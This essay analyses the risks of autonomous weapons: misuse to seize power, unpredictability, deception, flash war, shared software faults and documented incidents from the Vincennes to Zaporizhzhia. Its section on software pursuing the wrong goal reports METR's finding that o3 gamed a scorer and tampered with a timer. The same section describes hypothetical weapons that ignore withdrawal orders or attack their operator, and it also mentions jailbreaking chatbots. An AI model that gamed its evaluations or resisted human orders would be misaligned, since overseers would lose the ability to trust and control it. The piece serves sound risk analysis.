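Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that a leader could use them to seize or keep power. Amodei argues that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane those people will be. An autocracy with a large enough autonomous force would no longer face that limit. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

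Amodei extends the argument to democracies. The United States limits domestic use of its armed forces through laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to police civilians. Amodei thinks AI tools could let a government get around such safeguards because there would be too few "fingers on the button": a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He does not call for a ban, noting that drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence. Instead, he asks for caution, safeguards and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Anthropic itself provides AI to US defence and intelligence agencies.

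An autonomous force makes an order to fire on a crowd more likely to be carried out, because fewer people have to obey it. Suppose that each soldier independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and that the operation fails if anyone refuses. It then goes ahead 95% of the time with one soldier, but only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰) with a hundred. These figures are not realistic, because officers replace or punish those who refuse, and soldiers tend to refuse together or not at all. But an operation is still more likely to go ahead when it needs fewer people.

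The attacks in Kherson are evidence against putting much trust in human refusal. For more than a year, pilots attacked pedestrians and ambulances they could see on their screens. The reports cannot show how many others refused, since a pilot who declines to strike leaves no video, but they do show that enough were willing to keep the attacks going. Each attack needed only a few people, and commanders could fill their units with those who did not object. An army can also recruit people who are poorly placed to object. In October 2026 the same Commission concluded that Russia had recruited trafficked foreigners into its forces (United Nations in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*, 2026).

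Human refusal is therefore a weak protection for civilians on the other side of a front line, where a few willing pilots are enough to attack them. It is probably a stronger protection against a government that wants to control its own country, because that takes many thousands of soldiers and police, some of whom will have relatives among the people they are ordered to control. Amodei's argument is about the second situation, so the example of Kherson does not refute it.

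A drone army would still need engineers, mechanics, armourers and staff to run its computers, and any of them could refuse. But there would be fewer of them than the soldiers the drones replaced, and they would be further from the victims.

Using an autonomous drone army to seize or keep power is the most speculative form of misuse, and nobody has yet done it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that most of the weapons then in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous, and the drone army his essay describes depends on AI far more powerful than any that existed at the time.

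### Could machines refuse?

One way to reduce the danger of machines that obey every order is to build machines that refuse some orders. Developers already do something like this with chatbots. Amodei describes how Anthropic gives its AI model, Claude, a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Engineers might build a drone that will not operate over its own country's cities or attack anything that resembles an ambulance. Unlike a soldier, the drone could not be threatened into complying, and every drone in the fleet would refuse the same orders.

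But Amodei also explains that the chatbot version is fragile because users can "jailbreak" any model, tricking it into ignoring its prohibitions. Anthropic therefore runs a second program that detects and blocks dangerous answers about biological weapons, which for some models accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running them. Some companies have no such program, and those that do are not required to keep it. Amodei worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money.

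Building a weapon to refuse certain orders gives less protection if its user also owns it. Anthropic can refuse a customer because the company controls the model. A government that commissions its own drones can specify what they refuse, which it can't do with a soldier's conscience. If it plans to use the drones on protesters, it can leave out the prohibition or have engineers delete it.

The machine would also have to recognise an unlawful order. It is easy to program a drone not to fly over certain cities, since it only needs to track its position. A ban on killing peaceful opponents is harder to program, because a leader will call them terrorists, and the drone can't tell from a face on a list whether the person has done anything wrong.

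Built-in refusal is thus more promising against a rogue officer or a thief than against the government that owns the weapon. Requiring several people in separate institutions to authorise a mission might help against a government, but that again relies on people being willing to refuse.

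## Why do autonomous weapons do things nobody intended?

An autonomous weapon can follow its software exactly and still strike something its user did not intend, because the user sets a target profile rather than choosing the specific target. Broken parts and coding errors cause some unintended strikes, but others result from what the weapon encounters, so inspecting the weapon alone would not reveal their cause.

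### Reliable, predictable and understandable

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its function without failing. Predictability in a narrow sense means knowing how the weapon works, and in a broad sense means knowing what will happen if someone uses it.

A well-made anti-personnel mine explodes every time enough weight presses on it, so it is reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. But its consequences are highly unpredictable because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering munitions that home in on radars. Such a munition may find and hit the right type of radar every time, yet its user does not know which radar it will attack or whether civilians will be nearby. Conversely, a mortar whose shells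 often fail to explode is unreliable, but its crew may have a good idea of what the working shells will hit.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, considers both predictability and understandability, which requires that people can make sense of why a system does what it does. A weapon can have one quality without the other. A mine's fuse is easy to understand, but understanding it does not help anyone foresee who the mine's victims will be. After thousands of trials over one stretch of desert, testers may know how often a program recognises the tanks there without knowing which features of the image it uses. If they knew that it relied on the tanks' shadows, they could also foresee recognition problems on overcast days.

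Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they vary with the weapon's surroundings and the operator's capacity to understand the system. A drone may be fairly predictable to its designer over open sea but much less so to a newly trained soldier over a town.

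### Unfamiliar conditions

Software that learns from examples works best on data similar to those examples. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about Holland Michel's UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns* (2021), gives the hypothetical example of a camera trained in the glare of a desert test range that misinterprets a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. It also reports that in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same demonstration, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

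Soldiers can watch for errors found in testing, but they have no reason to expect one that never appeared there, such as an infrared sensor reading the heat of several radiators as a group of people. Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns" because armies can be sure that some will happen without knowing which. Holland Michel's description of autonomous systems' failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", in UNIDIR's announcement of the report, is fair for conditions that nobody thought to test but too strong for those that testers have covered.

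Software can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Colijn and Podar (2025) call this degradation in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It happens when the world changes and nobody retrains the model. For example, if an army adopts new uniforms during a war, a drone that performed well in spring may perform badly by autumn, even over the same fields.

### When real targets are rare

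Even an accurate recognition program can be wrong about most of the objects it identifies as targets, if real targets are rare. Suppose a fleet of tank-hunting drones examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks. The software detects 99% of tanks and wrongly identifies 1% of everything else as a tank:

- True detections: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False detections: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9, or about 100.

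Only about 9% of the roughly 110 matches are tanks. If the drones attack every match, about ten strikes in eleven will be wrong, though a commander who hears that the software is "99% accurate" might expect one in a hundred. A drone that has a single warhead and attacks the first match it finds also has about a 9% chance of hitting a tank.

The same drones would do far better against an armoured column. If 50 of the 100 objects they examine are tanks, they make 49.5 true detections and 0.5 false ones on average, so about 99% of the matches are correct. To make nine in ten matches correct among the 10,000 objects, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to about one in 9,000. They can lower the rate by requiring a closer match before a drone attacks, but the drones will then miss more tanks.

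False alarms would be more common for objects that look like tanks. The software might often mistake a combine harvester or a digger for a tank, but hardly ever a bicycle. A false-alarm rate that averages 1% across a region could therefore be much higher in a farming village at harvest time. Rare civilian objects that resemble targets are a particular problem, because the training pictures may include few or none of them.

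### Deception and changes after launch

An enemy will look for these errors. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. In another experiment, an object-recognition program identified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Neither system was a weapon, and newer software may resist these tricks. But in both cases, people caused the error without access to the software.

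An army that knows a drone looks for the outline of a tank can put out inflatable tanks to waste the drones, or park real tanks among houses. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists this sort of manipulation alongside hacking and software errors as a possible cause of failure. An enemy might also tamper with the pictures used to train a system, long before a battle. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) includes attacks on how a system learns among the security risks of AI.

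Making a weapon harder to deceive can make it less predictable. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that designers may add randomness so that enemies cannot learn to manipulate the system. The effect on the user depends on what is random. A drone that takes a random route within a fixed area surprises the enemy without changing which objects the drone attacks. If its threshold for matching an object to a target also varied at random, its commander could no longer tell which objects were at risk.

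A reliable weapon that nobody is trying to deceive can still make an unintended strike if circumstances change after launch. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a drone without a radio link that took off at 11.50 may attack a tank at 12.10, although the reason for attacking no longer exists.

If a weapon keeps learning during use, its software changes as well as its surroundings. Colijn and Podar warn that a self-adapting weapon could alter its own operating parameters in ways operators cannot monitor. Suppose a drone updates how it recognizes tanks after every strike, and wrongly records a burning tractor as a tank. It then becomes more likely to attack the next tractor, and each further error reinforces the mistake. The drone would also be running software that nobody had tested, since the tests were done on an earlier version. Developers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment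 and retraining it only between missions, when they can test the result.

### Opaque models

Kwik and Van Engers explain that militaries want automation mainly for speed and for places where communications fail. This leads them to automate complicated tasks in surroundings that sensors can only partly observe, that contain other people and machines, and that may change while the software is still calculating. A programmer can write rules for recognising a missile by its speed and course, but nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a fighter in a crowded street. Developers therefore use models that learn their own rules. This software is the hardest to understand, even for its makers, and militaries tend to use it in the least predictable surroundings.

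UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could produce formal proofs of how machine-learning systems would behave. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) still described this as the usual situation, and added that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. For the tank-hunting drone, mud on a tractor or a slightly different camera angle might raise the match score above the threshold. Tests can cover only a small share of the possible images.

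Opacity matters more when the software controls the attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that giving an opaque recognition system authority over engagements could lead to mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. If the same system only highlights objects for an analyst, the analyst may notice the mistake, although people often trust machines too much.

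More transparent software would not make an autonomous weapon fully predictable. The ICRC points out that even software with fixed, handwritten rules can have unforeseeable effects when the task is complex and the surroundings vary.

### Accidents in complex systems

Some accidents arise from the way a system's parts interact rather than from a single faulty part. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see or did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, a problem in one part immediately affects the next. Small failures can then combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

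UNIDIR applies this theory to autonomous weapons. It cites Perrow's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators did not believe some instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. A weapon's supervisor could be in a similar position. Suppose a drone's navigation unit loses its satellite signal and switches to a backup map that uses a slightly different grid. The drone reports that it is inside its permitted area when it is over the next village. The backup and the boundary check both work properly, but together they produce a strike in the wrong place. The supervisor sees a normal status report and has no reason to abort.

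The drone's backup map was meant to make it safer. UNIDIR warns that such redundancy, meaning extra parts that take over when others fail, can cause accidents. It adds connections that may interact in unexpected ways, makes the system harder to understand, and may encourage operators to take more risks because they feel protected.

Other, more optimistic researchers point to organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with fewer accidents than expected. They credit good organisation, constant training and a habit of worrying about failure, a view known as "high reliability" theory. UNIDIR doubts that a careful human crew can achieve as much when the weapon operates largely outside the crew's control. Perrow's theory probably applies less to one drone with a camera and a simple target profile than to a network of sensors, command software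 and launchers, where far more parts can interact.

### Flash war

The most alarming interactions might be between weapons on opposing sides. UNIDIR calls inadvertent interactions of this kind "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in financial markets, where automated trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

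Suppose two countries in a tense standoff each patrol a strait with armed, unmanned boats. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing net. The other side's software classifies the turn as an attack run and switches on its targeting radar. The first boat is programmed to treat a targeting radar as a hostile act, so it fires. Other boats nearby detect the shot and respond. If each reaction takes half a second, twenty could occur in ten seconds, while officers on both sides are still reading the first alert. The boats have started fighting without either government deciding to, even though each boat followed its rules.

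Testing one side's boats might not reveal the danger, because it comes from how the two sides' boats interact, and neither navy has the other's software. The ICRC has a related concern about swarms, whose members interact so much that the group can behave in ways nobody designed, even when they all belong to one army.

Flash war is still a theory, based on an analogy with automated trading. Trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times a second, but boats and missiles take time to move, which may give people a chance to intervene. The analogy fits best where weapons are already close together and react within seconds, as missile defences do.

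### One fault in many weapons

A fault in software that many weapons share can cause many errors at once. Suppose 1,000 human operators each decide once whether to fire, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong strike. On average they will make 10 errors. About 19 times in 20, the number will be between 4 and 16, and the chance that all 1,000 make an error is effectively zero.

Now suppose 1,000 drones run identical software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions will trigger a software fault in every drone. The average is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 errors, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. An army that compared only the averages would think the drones and the human operators were equally safe.

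The example simplifies both cases. Human operators often share the same faulty intelligence or obey the same bad order, so their errors are not fully independent. Drones spread along a front encounter different weather and objects, so a fault may affect only some of them. Still, a thousand people differ from one another more than a thousand copies of a program do. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side because they all fail in the same way.

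The harm a fault does also depends on how soon someone can intervene. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do before a human operator takes corrective action. If the army launches the drones ten at a time and checks the results, it may stop after ten wrong strikes. If it launches all 1,000 together without radio links, nobody can stop them. That is a loss of control, meaning that the people responsible can no longer direct, limit or stop a weapon in time.

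### Software that pursues the wrong goal

Some AI safety researchers fear a stronger loss of control, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. This can happen through reward hacking, where a system trained to earn points finds a way of earning them that defeats the purpose of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program, the model produced code that found the correct answer in the scoring software, returned it, and interfered with the timer.

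Another possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program could still get past the game's obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the far right.

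Colijn and Podar apply both ideas to weapons. In one of their scenarios, a weapon whose task is to reduce the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. In another, an autonomous weapon ignores an order to withdraw because the order conflicts with its goal of defending a position. These invented scenarios show what could go wrong with a weapon that learns by reward and makes its own plans, but they are not evidence that any fielded weapon has behaved this way.

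A well-known story about a US drone illustrates reward hacking well, but it was invented. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. According to Hamilton, the drone killed its operator for forbidding some of the strikes. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used. News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment", and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

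Unlike the systems in these stories, most drones that recognise targets use a program that only scores pictures. The program does not plan and has no concept of an operator or of being switched off, so it will not look for ways round an order to stop. It can still learn the wrong rule from its training pictures, a simpler problem related to goal misgeneralisation, and this may kill people.

People can also lose control of a weapon without any resistance from the machine. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) describes a Russian drone that struck in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its makers had trained it to identify propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage; the makers had given the drone no link to an operator, so nobody could have called it off. Spazian and colleagues observe that intelligent systems become more autonomous because people choose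 to make them so, not spontaneously.

Software agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are closer to the systems that worry safety researchers, because they can plan and carry out a series of steps. In this literature, their military use is mostly in headquarters software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a "predictability problem" with using them in decision support, which is that their behavior is hard to anticipate even when they function as designed. They may invent facts or detect patterns that do not exist, particularly in new conditions, though thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. If an army let such an agent choose a drone's target profile and search area, the agent's error could cause a mistaken strike even if the drone worked perfectly.

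Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a single rogue physical weapon is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it will run out of fuel and ammunition. They are more worried about AI agents that carry out cyber-attacks, which can copy themselves and need neither. Their argument is persuasive for one drone, but less so for a large fleet with a shared fault, which could do great harm before its fuel ran out, or for a mistaken exchange of fire that leads people to start a war.

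## What do recorded incidents with autonomous weapons show?

Public evidence about autonomous weapons harming the wrong people is limited. In two of the best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, the crews of air defence systems decided to fire, so neither system was acting as an autonomous weapon at the time. The cases are still useful because the crews depended on automated tracking and investigators published far more about them than about any recent drone strike.

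### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares what the crew remembered with what the ship's computers recorded.

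The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many targets at once. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The crew had to do that while fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had fouled, and a full turn at 30 knots had tipped the ship sharply to one side. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and the captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for little more than half that time.

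The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft answer radio queries with coded replies, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner sent a civilian reply throughout, but an operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the console kept reading IFF replies from the area over Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

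The crew then got the airliner's altitude wrong. Aegis showed it climbing throughout, reaching nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. A petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the readings to fit his conviction that he was tracking a fighter, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

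A careful crew would probably have prevented the deaths. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, though partly because of its path relative to his own ship. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, since it was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings. This is a good defence of Rogers, who had less than a minute at the end, but a weaker defence of the adviser, who only had to look at his screen.

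Making Aegis more predictable would not have helped, because it already behaved as expected. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the leaked findings the same way. But as in the Tempe crash, the design contributed even though nothing malfunctioned. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, and the operator had to move the IFF reading area by hand. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

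Rogers believed he was defending his ship, so this was not misuse. Fogarty found no negligence either. A more senior general sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The investigators belonged to the same armed forces as the crew, and an outsider might have judged the failure to check the altitude more harshly.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

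US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British and an American fighter during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot's software classified objects by criteria that included speed, altitude and angle of descent. These pre-programmed criteria were very broad and covered missiles from all over the world, according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, so the Tornado could meet them too.

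The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have exposed the mistake, had failed, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure that the aircrew could not see. The battery was in what the military calls "autonomous mode", but this referred to its communications, and people still decided whether to fire. These operators were newly trained, had less than a minute to decide, and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

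This crew followed its procedures and rules of engagement, so another crew with the same training, screen and minute to decide would probably have fired too. The operator test has a different result for the commanders, who could have narrowed the criteria or required some confirmation before a battery fired in self-defence, though at some risk of losing the battery to a real missile. On the machine test, the software applied its criteria correctly, but the two airmen would have survived if a missile symbol had meant a missile, as the crew expected.

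The causes of Patriot's friendly fire problems went back years. Patriot officers had trained for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found its operating protocol "largely automatic", according to MIT Technology Review. SpaceNews reports that the board wanted troops to play a greater part in choosing targets. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

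The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. That figure matches the two friendly aircraft and roughly nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots shot down. It also illustrates the problem with rare targets, since the United States and its allies had expected a stronger enemy and deployed more than 60 batteries against very few missiles.

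### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

Writers often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as the first autonomous weapon to have attacked people. The claim rests on two paragraphs in a report by a panel of experts on the arms embargo against Libya (United Nations, 2021). According to the panel, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of their rival, Khalifa Haftar, in 2020, and drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted these troops down and "remotely engaged" them. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

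The "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one, so the passage describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but not necessarily how anyone used it. The two paragraphs give no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike and attribute no deaths to one. The panel is more definite about who supplied the Kargu-2, and elsewhere lists Turkey's transfer of it as a breach of the embargo.

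The substitution tests can only be applied to a harm, and these paragraphs do not establish one. Even if a Kargu-2 did kill retreating soldiers by itself, that would not show that anything went wrong. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so a careful operator with a perfect machine might have killed the same people. If the weapon struck men who were surrendering, the result of the tests would depend on whether a pilot was watching and could have called off the attack.

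### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The strongest evidence of an autonomous weapon killing civilians comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, exploded on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported the case in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian experts and officials said that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, they said, its software picked the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

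A Russian AI-guided drone killed three civilians in Ukraine when it crashed before reaching its targets. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

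Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they found cameras but no antennas, and that none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot controlled the drones by radio, but it does not show that software chose a target, since a drone flying to preset coordinates does not need a radio either.

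The drones each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Its contents were not encrypted, and investigators found terrain images, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it would attack. The code is the best evidence that the drone chose its own aim point.

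Sources outside Ukraine support part of this. Some of the AI-guided drones had failed to explode, and officials showed two of them to Times reporters, who photographed the computers. Nvidia confirmed the model and said that it does not sell the product in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began.

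Other parts rely on statements by Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Meduza points out that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and in these accounts only the Ukrainian side had read the code. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident by August, when *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) described it. None of the accounts explains why the drone hit the building. The cause could have been poor navigation, a mechanical fault or something the defenders did.

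Even if the Ukrainian account is accurate, the drone may not have been "fully autonomous". People chose the petrol station and left the software to pick a point within it. If the tanks at that station count as a specific group of targets, the drone was semi-autonomous under the US directive.

Under the operator test, a lawful and careful operator clearly would not have sent the drone to the petrol station, and the three people would have lived. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose, and none of the accounts mentions one. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, but it is not clear why.

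A drone that worked as expected might also have saved them, because it would have passed the building. But it would then have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station, where it could have killed the same people or others. The choice of target put civilians in danger, and even a perfectly reliable drone would not have prevented that. The crash largely determined which civilians died.

### Tests at the front

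In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that drones killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a 2024 trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar and searched for targets themselves. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account.

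AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes an interview in which Kokhanovskyy said of the drones' setting, "Everything it sees will be killed." If a medic or a surrendering soldier had been in the area, the drones would have killed them while working as intended, and only a more careful operator could have prevented those deaths. The deaths might also have gone undiscovered, because the drones sent back no video. Ukraine has also carried out test attacks in Russian-occupied Crimea with systems that select their own targets, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks as of August 2026.

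### How often does each kind of harm happen?

People learned the details of these incidents partly through luck. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving, exceeding 500 miles an hour and flying outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported after Fogarty finished his investigation that all three statements were wrong. Without the ship's data tapes, they might have gone uncorrected. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the software only because its makers had not encrypted it.

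Mistakes can also enter the record later. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a drone that "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to Kramer's sources, people selected the station and the drone missed it. Anyone counting incidents from the database alone would probably attribute this one to the machine rather than to the people who chose the target.

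Reporting is selective and could overstate either kind of harm. A drone that malfunctions over an empty field attracts no attention, and armies have good reason to keep failed tests secret. Misuse usually leaves victims and witnesses, and in Kherson the perpetrators published the videos themselves. But an army can also pass off misuse as a malfunction, and this is easier if, as Small Wars Journal warns, the drones leave no operator logs or video. If there were 100 wrongful strikes of each kind, and the public heard about 30 of the deliberate ones and 5 of the malfunctions, misuse would look six times as common as malfunctions.

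What the records show also depends on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in the 1991 Gulf War. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and its tracking calculation had become less accurate the longer it ran. This is close to a pure software fault, but it is easy to leave out of a list of harm by autonomous weapons because the Scud did the damage.

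People's decisions contributed to the deaths in the Vincennes, Tornado and Zaporizhzhia cases, so none of the three was caused by a machine fault alone. Three cases are too few to show that this is typical, and these three are not a random sample. Even if machine faults alone caused 63% of all such incidents, about 5% of random samples of three would include none of those incidents (0.37³).

A count of incidents is also of little use without the number of missions. According to Meduza, armies until recently used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, so for now most strikes in any tally of drone strikes will reflect people's choices, even if autonomous drones turn out to be very error-prone. Patriot's 18% is the only failure rate in any of these cases, and it covers one system in one short war. To calculate a similar figure for autonomous drones, an army would have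 to know what each one hit, which is difficult when the drones send nothing back.

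## When operators trust a faulty machine, is that misuse or malfunction?

The best-documented cases of armies relying too much on targeting software involve decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve, rather than autonomous weapons. These cases still matter for autonomous weapons because human approval is a commonly proposed safeguard against machine error, and armies have already tried it on a large scale with decision-support systems.

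Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. An officer who does this does not mean to hit the wrong people, and the software may be working as its makers promised, so neither "misuse" nor "malfunction" describes the result well.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The mistake behind the strike was years old. Air Force Times, citing satellite analysis by Amnesty International, reports that the school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

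US military records continued to list the building as part of the base. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that, as The Decoder also reports, was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The correction therefore never reached the people who planned the strike.

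Those planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It brings drone video, satellite images, radar and text reports together on one screen and recommends targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and some of the targets had been on file for years.

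Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which relies on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the fullest account of what went wrong at this stage. According to these people, whose account is summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Ifeng reports that some of these staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

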